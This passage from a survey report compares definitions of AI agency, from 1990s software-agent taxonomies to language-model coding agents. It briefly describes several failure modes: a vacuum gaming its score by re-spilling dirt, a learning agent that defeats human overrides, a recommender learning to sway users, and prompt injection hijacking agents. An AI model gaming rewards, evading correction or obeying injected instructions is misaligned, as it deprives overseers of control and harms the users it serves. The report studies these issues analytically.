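- Mobility runs from static agents, through scripts that travel before they start, to agents that can stop halfway through a job, move and resume.

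The paper's example is a program that helps someone read internet newsgroups. Every half-hour, a timer triggers it to look for new messages. When it finds one about Java security, it follows a rule to save the message in a special group for the user. This program is static, reasons with rules and interacts with one application. IBM thought most agents in use were similarly static and capable of some reasoning, and expected agents to gain agency and mobility soon.

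IBM defined the agency axis by autonomy and authority, but most of its steps concern what the agent interacts with, and the two may not match. For example, a program that negotiates with other agents but needs its user's approval for every offer would rank high by what it interacts with but low by its authority.

Franklin and Graesser's matrix avoids this problem by giving each property its own dimension. Their definition of an agent already requires four of the nine properties they list. The other five are communication, learning, mobility, flexibility (the agent's actions aren't scripted) and character (a believable personality). If an agent either has or lacks each of these five, there are again 32 combinations, and every agent fits exactly one.

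Someone still has to decide how much learning or character is enough. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Agent Design Space* uses ten, including how far ahead an agent plans and whether it can observe the whole state of its world. Even if each had only two values, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to study separately.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

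In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) designed a way to classify agents for people who have to regulate or oversee them. They compared seven definitions from computer science, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, and settled on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each dimension has a scale from 0 to 5.

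They adapted the autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Like Feng and colleagues' levels, it depends on what a person still has to do. These are the scales for autonomy, goal complexity and generality:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the client dictates | Has no goal | Can't do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone, with the client directly overseeing the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
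| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the client stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the client's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human thought |
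| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A simulated environment is closed off and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, for example by giving advice. In a physical environment, it acts directly on material things.

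| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observation only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row of the table, the efficacy level is impact + environment − 1, where the three degrees of impact and the three environments are each numbered from 1 to 3. An agent with almost complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same rating, 3, as one that can make only minor changes to the physical world. It isn't obvious that these should be equal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as initial guidance whose weights may need adjusting.

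Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three environments leave out much of what software agents do. An agent that deletes a company's customer records isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to act for it, and doesn't handle physical objects. Their own example, an AI that could make market trades worth millions of dollars without human approval, is just as hard to place.

### Four agents and their profiles

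Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agent's four ratings its "agentic profile". They rated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 used only for chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control, and Waymo's self-driving car:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
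| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a lower autonomy rating because a person has to start each task and check the answer. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Waymo's car can drive through traffic alone, though it may ask a human for help in unusual cases. It gets a high efficacy rating because its actions affect passengers and other vehicles and are hard to undo, but its abilities are limited to driving.

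No single ladder could preserve all these ratings. Waymo's car rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. AlphaGo rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on everything else. Putting these systems on one ladder would mean ignoring some of these differences or deciding how much autonomy makes up for a given lack of generality.

Some of the ratings are debatable. AlphaGo gets only 2 for goal complexity because it has a single goal, winning. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices at each junction, and Go fits that description fairly well. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3, the level for agents that can break a goal into subgoals, although they say it can't reason well enough to do this when the goal is too complex. They suggest a more measurable standard, based on how many steps people typically need for the tasks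 an agent can reliably complete.

A profile describes a model together with its tools and the place where it runs. Giving a chat model access to a company's systems may raise its efficacy without changing the model itself. Adding memory can raise its goal complexity by letting it pursue a plan for longer. The same model can therefore have several profiles, although each version of the agent has only one at a time.

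### What changed after 1996

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has a dimension for autonomy, but not for Nwana's other two primary attributes, cooperation and learning, or for mobility, one of IBM's axes. They discuss how agents might coordinate or collude, but they don't rate an agent's ability to cooperate. Mobility matters less when an agent can use a distant service by sending it requests, as Etzioni and Weld's Softbot already did.

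The change probably reflects a different purpose. Nwana was surveying what researchers had built, so it made sense to sort programs by whether they learned or moved between computers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to know how much supervision an agent needs, which depends more on what it can affect and how widely people can use it. A 1990s mail-sorting assistant could lose an important message, but it couldn't do much damage outside its user's mailbox.

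Efficacy is close to Croft's competency, since both concern an agent's power to change its environment. But competency describes how well an agent performs a task, while efficacy describes the consequences of what it does. AlphaGo is extremely competent at Go but has an efficacy of only 1, while a badly programmed delivery van could have high efficacy because it might hit someone.

The scheme has no measure of amenability. Its autonomy scale covers how much control the client keeps, but not how well the agent responds to that control or adapts to the client's goals. Two shopping assistants could have the same profile even if one served its user and the other favoured shops that paid its maker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat alignment as something for overseers to check, and expect this to be harder when an agent's goals are complex. Leaving alignment out of the profile is reasonable if nobody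 can rate it reliably in advance, but a client then can't use the profile to choose between the two assistants.

### What an agent's place predicts

Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, wanted a scheme that would help engineers choose a design. He called Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy a "general, rather philosophical attempt" that didn't reflect the needs of system designers, and he didn't use Nwana's because it covered only software. His own grid has six cells, sorting agents by whether they are hardware or software and whether they deal mainly with their environment, other agents or people.

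Müller based his practical advice on what researchers had built with each design. For a robot that works alone, he recommends a hybrid of reactive rules and planning. For a software assistant, he thinks the internal design matters less than getting the user's profile right. He offers these as rules of thumb and notes that a design nobody has tried for some purpose might still suit it.

Müller's grid is more useful to a designer than a label like "entertainment agent", but it doesn't always put a program in a single cell. He describes ShopBot, a shopping program, as both an assistant that keeps the user's profile and an autonomous agent that searches the internet, so it occupies two cells unless one counts it as two agents.

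Russell and Norvig's ladder allows more specific predictions. A simple reflex taxi will misjudge the lights of some older cars, and somebody will have to rewrite its rules to send it to a new destination, whereas a goal-based taxi only needs to be given the destination. But placing a program on the ladder requires knowing how it works inside, which is harder to find out for a trained neural network than for handwritten rules.

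Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each dimension to recommend a kind of oversight. An agent at autonomy level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Higher efficacy requires stricter safety measures. Goal complexity affects how people can check an agent's work. They can compare its summaries with human ones, but to check a long plan with many trade-offs, they may need to examine its internal reasoning. Generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough.

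Part of this follows from how they built the scales. They designed the efficacy levels to represent increasing potential impact and risk, so agents with high efficacy would be expected to need more safeguards. They give reasons for their recommendations but don't test whether the profiles predict harm. Researchers could test this by having several people rate agents before release, checking whether the raters agree, and comparing the ratings with later accidents.

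## Agency in AI research compared with the software definitions

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is among the best known in AI research, and is one of those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared. Some 200 colleges and universities were using Russell and Norvig's textbook in 1995. Under their definition, anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its environment and acting on it is an agent, even if it has no independence or intelligence. A software agent senses keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

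### The agent function

Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by a mathematical function, *f*: P* → A, which gives the agent's action for each possible history of percepts. P* is the set of all such histories, and A is the set of actions.

Their simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world with two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. Under one agent function, it sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A program could implement this function by looking up each percept history in a table or by applying the rule directly. A table is infeasible for larger problems, since one for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

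Almost anything has an agent function. For example, a calculator displays 4 after someone types "2 + 2 =", and a clock is an agent whose history of percepts is always empty. Russell and Norvig accept both examples but add that describing a calculator this way hardly helps anyone understand it. They meant the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to separate agents from everything else. The thermostat and the payroll program are therefore not counterexamples to their definition, though they might be to Franklin and Graesser's.

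*Three Paradigms of Rational Agency* (Barnard and Simon, 2003) distinguishes narrow agents within this very broad class. Broad agents include glaciers and forest fires, because these help to explain changes in the world. Narrow agents can also pursue goals, which Barnard and Simon think requires the ability to represent a goal. Russell and Norvig don't require this, and point out in their 1995 edition that a program can calculate square roots without containing any statement of its goal. Barnard and Simon's requirement matches ordinary usage better, but they admit that they have no reliable way to tell real purpose from apparent purpose.

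### Rational agents and reward

To judge how well an agent acts, someone has to choose a performance measure, which scores what happens in the environment. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designer built in.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets a point for each clean square after each of 1,000 steps, and both squares start dirty. It cleans the first square, moves, and cleans the second, earning 1, 1 and 2 points. It then earns 2 points on each of the remaining 997 steps, for a total of 1,998. No other agent could beat this score, so its behaviour is rational under this measure. But its rule keeps it moving back and forth after both squares are clean. If the measure also subtracts a point for each move, the same behaviour is irrational, because its 998 moves reduce its score to 1,000, while an agent that stopped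 after cleaning both squares would score 1,997.

An agent usually can't be sure what its actions will achieve. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

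- if it chooses right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it chooses left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Russell and Norvig first give a rough definition of the right action as the one that makes the agent most successful. Barnard and Simon object that this would make any successful agent rational, even a lucky one. The full definition avoids this problem by referring to expected success, so a mouse that makes the right choice is still rational if it then slips.

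In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, following the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describe a cycle in which the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward. From this feedback it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that should bring it as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount factor is γ, a reward *k* steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, so with γ = 0.9, a reward worth 1 now is worth 0.81 two steps away.

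The reward works like a performance measure, but the agent receives it as feedback while it learns. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner does not receive its score.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

These frameworks are useful once someone has decided to treat a system as an agent, but they don't say when that is justified. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to answer this by turning Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that connects inputs to outputs. An agent description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer starts by considering the two equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

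P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over all the goals, or all the rules, that the observer considers.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. The odds also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient.

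They also discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is curved. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose a move without searching ahead, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

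Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise a device description fitted better. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they present their definition as relative to an observer.

Kenton and colleagues raise the more serious problem that a test based only on what a system actually does might classify a rock as an agent. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it wanted to stop the water.

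### Would it have acted differently?

The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore count something as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. For the mouse on the ice, their test works roughly like this:

1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to discover this. If the mouse starts choosing left, its decisions respond to the location of the cheese.
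2. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If it no longer responds to the location of the cheese, it had been choosing for the sake of the result.
3. Separate its goal from its means. The mouse also responds to how slippery the ice is, but it stops doing so if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a formal version of this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals if certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to each change, but real mice and programs often don't.

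The procedure can reveal a goal that designers missed. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other researchers had earlier proposed rewarding a content recommender for clicks predicted from a model of its users' original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers would probably build the model from past users' clicks. The predictions would then reflect how recommendations had changed people's opinions, and the recommender could still learn to influence its users.

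A thermostat is not an agent by this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because the policy has stopped learning.

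The test is too easy to pass if a system's makers count as part of the system. A potter would make a cup differently if liquids behaved differently, so the cup and the potter together pass too, although the potter seems to supply all the agency. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That may explain why a thermostat looks purposeful, but we learn little from it about the thermostat itself.

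*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of their definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For example, if a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time, the method measures how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this behaviour.

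For each level of success, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible about the mouse. They then pick the level that best predicts the mouse's choices, here 80%, and compare its predictions with random guessing. The average log probability of the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 under these predictions, and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 under random guessing between two directions. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness.

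A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, because the basic measure does not distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff. Making the policies more random lowered their scores. Enlarging the target from one square to several also lowered the best policy's score, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of goal-directed behavior.

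The result depends heavily on which goals the researchers consider. If they overlook the right one, a very purposeful system may score low. They also have to exclude trivial goals. Any policy without randomness is perfectly directed towards producing its own outputs, so measuring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For example, a mouse that wants cheese behaves the same as one wandering at random if there is no cheese in the grid. This case isn't very damaging to the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, who prove that it gives zero whenever a system can't affect the supposed goal. They also say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for the goal and doesn't prove that the goal is absent.

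Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals predict the same behaviour in the maze. Researchers could tell them apart by offering the mouse other food, but they could always describe the goal more finely.

Another example has two mice that watch each other while looking for cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other one decides, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. This shows that goal-directedness can be very hard to compute, but something can be hard to compute and still be objective, as the weather is.

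### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without making some prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They begin with four conditions for agency and argue that each requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. If a person is using a stick, the boundary might include the stick or leave it out.
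- An agent is the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test for something like this can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- An agent has goals. One could describe a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock, so somebody has to decide which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

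Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Their examples support the claim that some choice is always necessary, but not that every choice is equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have rules for converting a measurement from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency. They call the choices arbitrary, but they also hope to find principles for making them, such as preferring the frame that predicts best. If they find a good principle, the choices won't be arbitrary.

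### Clients, goals and competence

None of these accounts from AI research requires an agent to act for a client. The mouse, for example, isn't looking for cheese on anyone else's behalf. People who wrote about software agents were already divided on this point. Croft and Nwana require a client, while Wooldridge and Jennings don't, and neither do Franklin and Graesser. Kolt notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists, whose definitions concern acting for a principal.

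Definitions differ more on whose goals an agent pursues. Croft says they are the client's, while Franklin and Graesser say they are the agent's own, even if a designer supplied them. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a measure "imposed by some authority", and in reinforcement learning somebody usually designs the reward. Orseau and MacDermott and their colleagues look for the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted that goal.

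These answers differ when a designer chooses a poor performance measure. A vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up can raise its score by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and collecting it again. To Russell and Norvig, it is a rational agent with a poor performance measure, but by Croft's definition it has poor amenability because its owner wanted a clean floor.

In practice, people set the goals of most AI agents, and the agents choose the steps. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that the people operating an AI system mostly specify what it should achieve, as when a passenger gives a self-driving car a destination.

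Croft requires agents to be competent, whereas AI researchers generally treat competence as something to measure. A terrible chess program is still an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately allow for every level of skill, but a low score on their measure could mean either that a system is bad at reaching a goal or that it isn't pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that distinguishes these two cases by testing what a system can do and then checking how much of that ability it uses.

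AI researchers disagree about whether an agent must learn. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's fixed network as an agent, while Kenton and colleagues generally exclude a policy that has stopped learning. Russell and Norvig don't require learning for agency, but they expect a rational agent to learn whenever its built-in knowledge is incomplete. Among the software definitions, Croft's requires some adaptation, while Nwana's test allows an agent that doesn't learn.

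Communication matters much less in AI research than in the software definitions. Genesereth and Petrie define agents by the messages they exchange, and Wooldridge and Jennings require social ability, but Russell and Norvig's agent can treat other agents as part of its environment. An agent in AI research doesn't have to persist either. The mouse that MacDermott and colleagues measure makes only one choice, whereas Franklin and Graesser require an agent to act over time and Croft expects a software agent to keep running in the background.

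### Verdicts on the test cases

These are the results of applying the main definitions to the five test cases that are older than language models. The mail clerk example comes from Maes and Kozierok. Kenton and colleagues' test is applied to each system alone, excluding its makers. Many of the results apply a definition to a case that its source doesn't discuss.

| | Thermostat | Payroll program | MYCIN | Mail clerk | Computer virus |
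|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Croft | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Nwana's two attributes out of three | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
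| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | No | Disputed | No |

No case is classified the same way under every definition. The mail clerk comes closest, since no definition clearly excludes it. The table omits MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives a degree rather than a yes or no, and Abel and colleagues' account, which requires a frame to be specified first.

MYCIN asks its user questions, which affect what it senses next, so it may meet a condition that Franklin and Graesser thought the payroll program failed. But they also wrote that nobody should have to feed an agent its input or interpret its output, and MYCIN's users did both. Whether MYCIN meets Croft's definition depends on whether giving advice counts as a task. For Orseau and colleagues, the description "it wants to identify the infection" is much shorter than MYCIN's rules, but an observer would need considerable medical knowledge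 to predict anything from it. By contrast, Russell and Norvig's textbook lists a medical diagnosis system among its examples of agents, with questions, tests and treatments as its actions.

The mail clerk has social ability only if making suggestions to a user counts as communicating in a language. It is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, like the thermostat, because its rule, "do what the user did with similar messages", is about as simple as its goal, "put messages where the user wants them".

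Kenton and colleagues' test is also hard to apply to the clerk. If a fault made the "save" command delete messages, the clerk would keep using the command, because it copies its user's past actions and doesn't check the results. It would change its behavior only after the user noticed and began to act differently. The clerk and its user together would therefore pass the test, but the clerk alone probably wouldn't.

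Under Croft's definition, whether the virus is an agent depends on whose authorization counts. Under Orseau and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the virus always spreads by the same route, which is easy to describe with a rule, or keeps trying different weaknesses. The payroll program is a disputed case under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it may read back records it wrote the month before.

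### Amenability and corrigibility

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist when people try to correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Croft's amenability sounds similar, but Croft wrote before safety researchers adopted the term "corrigible", and none of the works above compares the two. The comparison is therefore this report's own interpretation of the two definitions.

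Amenability and corrigibility overlap where a client wants control. A program that lets its user change its settings is more amenable in Croft's sense, and if it accepts the changes without resistance, it is also corrigible. But corrigibility doesn't require adaptation. A payroll program is trivially corrigible because it stops when someone stops it, although it never adjusts to what its client wants. The assistant that keeps hiding newsletters after its user objects is arguably amenable, but it resists correction.

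An agent's ability to adapt can even undermine correction. Kenton and colleagues analyse reinforcement-learning agents whose decisions a human can override, and find that an agent's best policy generally depends on how the override works. In the mouse example, suppose the cheese is usually on the right and, instead of ice, an experimenter reverses the mouse's choice three times out of four. By the same arithmetic as before, choosing left now gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of the cheese and choosing right gives 0.30. A mouse that learns this will choose left, and the experimenter will usually carry it to the right. If the experimenter meant to keep the mouse away from the cheese, the correction has stopped working, even though the mouse never struggles. The mouse is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition because it adapts in this way.

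Amenability and corrigibility can also concern different people. Amenability concerns an agent's client, while the person who needs to correct the agent may be its developer or the owner of the computer it runs on. A virus that follows its author's commands is amenable to its author but not corrigible by anyone whose machine it infects.

Croft also makes amenability part of what an agent is, whereas corrigibility is a property that an agent may lack. A program that ignored its client's goals and resisted correction wouldn't be an agent under Croft's definition, but it would be under Russell and Norvig's, and safety researchers would worry about it more than about most other agents.

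## Language-model agents judged by the older definitions

The coding agent is the only one of the six test cases that writers in the 1990s didn't know about. Developers now often define such systems by how they work. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. Willison had been wary of the word for a couple of years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it, but now thought people agreed enough for it to be useful. A month earlier, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) had argued the opposite.

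A few weeks later, Willison complained that OpenAI was making the term less clear by defining an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". OpenAI's definition is vaguer than Willison's about how an agent works, but it includes a user the agent acts for and his doesn't, so the old split between agents as doers and agents as representatives remains.

### Model, tools, memory and loop

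A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus surrounding software that runs it in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a website shows the wrong date:

1. The surrounding software gives the model the request and a description of each available tool, such as one that opens files and one that runs tests.
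2. The model produces a structured instruction that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for instance which file to open.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text.
4. The model processes the longer text and produces another instruction, perhaps to change a line and run the tests again.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, or when the software or the programmer stops it.

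A model's context window, the text it can take in at once, serves as short-term memory. Many agents also have long-term memory, such as a searchable record of past attempts. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares the tools of language-model agents with those of older systems, in which agents followed plans written in advance and used shared objects through fixed, formal operations. A language model infers from a tool's description when the tool might help. This makes the agent more flexible but harder to predict and verify.

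Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the same model can be part of an agent in one product and not in another, depending on whether it runs in a loop. A model that answers one question and stops is like the payroll program, since it runs once and its output doesn't affect what it receives next. In a loop, the model's change to the code affects the next test result, so the system acts over time and influences what it later senses.

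### Autonomy and reactivity

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is a new name for what researchers have long called intelligent agents, and that these systems have all four properties of Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency. One of Botti's examples is IBM's account of an "agentic" smart home, in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. Language models add flexibility because they can break down an instruction that nobody anticipated, while an older agent might have only a fixed library of plans.

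Botti compares descriptions without testing any systems. Bădică and colleagues are more hesitant about the same four properties, particularly autonomy. They say that a language-model agent depends on its prompts and may respond differently to the same prompt. The second point seems a weak reason to doubt an agent's autonomy, because unpredictable behaviour makes an agent harder to rely on but doesn't mean that somebody else is directing it.

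The weak notion defines autonomy partly as operating without direct intervention, which coding agents can clearly do. It also requires agents to have some control over their own actions and internal state, and the evidence that coding agents have this control is mixed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably tell its owner's orders from orders that a stranger has hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The paper calls this weakness structural, not a bug that developers can fix.

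Even so, models vary greatly in how easily outsiders can take them over. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded about 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards. Anthropic commissioned the test, so its comparison with a competitor deserves some caution. But the range of results suggests that control over one's own actions is a matter of degree, which fits the wording "some kind of control".

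Reactivity is easier to grant, since a coding agent can try another change when a test fails. However, the model receives new information only when the loop adds it to the text. If a colleague edits a file while the model is producing its next instruction, the model will keep using the old version until it opens the file again. The weak notion requires a response "in good time", and a delay of a few seconds rarely matters for a website, though it might for air traffic control.

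### Initiative in a system that waits for a prompt

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) takes a more sceptical view of initiative, arguing that current systems have no goals apart from their prompts and that their apparent agency may be only an imitation learned from huge amounts of data.

The first half of this objection sets a stricter standard than the weak notion does. Jennings and Wooldridge's own example of pro-activeness, an imaginary program that looked up the last train home, was also working on a user's request. A coding agent does much the same if it corrects the date, notices the same mistake on another page and corrects that too. Croft's definition requires an agent to pursue its client's goals, so getting its goals from the prompt wouldn't count against it either.

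The second half concerns what goes on inside the system, which might matter for the strong notion because that notion involves beliefs and intentions. The weak notion only describes what a system does, and a system that imitates checking the trains still gets the user home.

The objection works better against Luck and d'Inverno, who require an autonomous agent to generate goals from its own motivations. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Michael Luck and Michael Wooldridge, accepts that language-model agents are proactive but adds that independence arises only when a model can generate its own prompts or insert information into them. Taken literally, this condition is easy to meet, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its next input on every pass through the loop. If the condition means that the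 model has to set its own tasks, few coding agents would meet it.

Some agents do start work without a new request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and found some agents that monitored e-mail and alerted people to urgent messages. Presumably somebody had told these agents to monitor the e-mail, so they decided when to send an alert but did not set the goal. Language-model agents seldom choose their own goals, but they generally take the initiative in how to pursue them, which is all the initiative that the weak notion of agency requires.

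### Is exchanging text social ability?

La Malfa and colleagues grant language-model agents reactivity and pro-activeness but deny that they have "native" social behaviour. They give three main reasons.

The first is that developers mostly train a model to answer a user, not to cooperate or compete with other agents. La Malfa and colleagues cite research in which models did badly at working out what others believe and intend. They also cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in systems of several language models to poor coordination or misalignment between the agents.

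Second, the cooperation usually comes from outside the models. A programmer assigns roles in the prompts, and a coordinating program decides which outputs each model receives. Some of these systems just take a majority vote among copies of a model. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that dealt explicitly with agents acting asynchronously, meaning that each agent works at its own pace and may receive a message during another task.

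Lastly, the agents communicate in ordinary language, which takes a lot of computation to process and is often ambiguous. "A car is coming" might be a remark, a warning or an order to get out of the road. In KQML, the older agent language, the message would carry a label showing which was meant. La Malfa and colleagues would keep ordinary language for unusual situations, such as errors, and use structured messages for routine ones.

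They also report replies to their position. Several companies build agents assuming that a coordinating program and a well-designed workflow are enough, without social training. Other researchers think ordinary language will work even for large groups, particularly as its costs fall.

The weak notion supports the companies' position. It doesn't specify how an agent acquired the ability to communicate or who arranged for it to meet other agents. Agents that often fail to coordinate are still interacting, though badly. The evidence about training is also from 2025 or earlier, so it may not describe newer models. La Malfa and colleagues have a stronger case if social ability means negotiating with agents that have different interests, since copies working for one user rarely have to do that.

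Petrie's test excludes programs that only need to answer each request with one reply. A copy of a model that receives a question, searches the web and returns a summary does only that, so Petrie would probably have called it a server. A copy that interrupts to report that another copy is searching the wrong archive would have a better claim to being an agent.

Wooldridge has been more positive about some of these systems. The abstract of his 2026 keynote talk, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, says language models give "new life to our old dream" of experts who solve problems together. It cites DeepMind's co-scientist as a system with exactly the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago. This is consistent with the criticism, because a system can have the right structure even if nobody trained its members for it.

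### The weak notion in military testing

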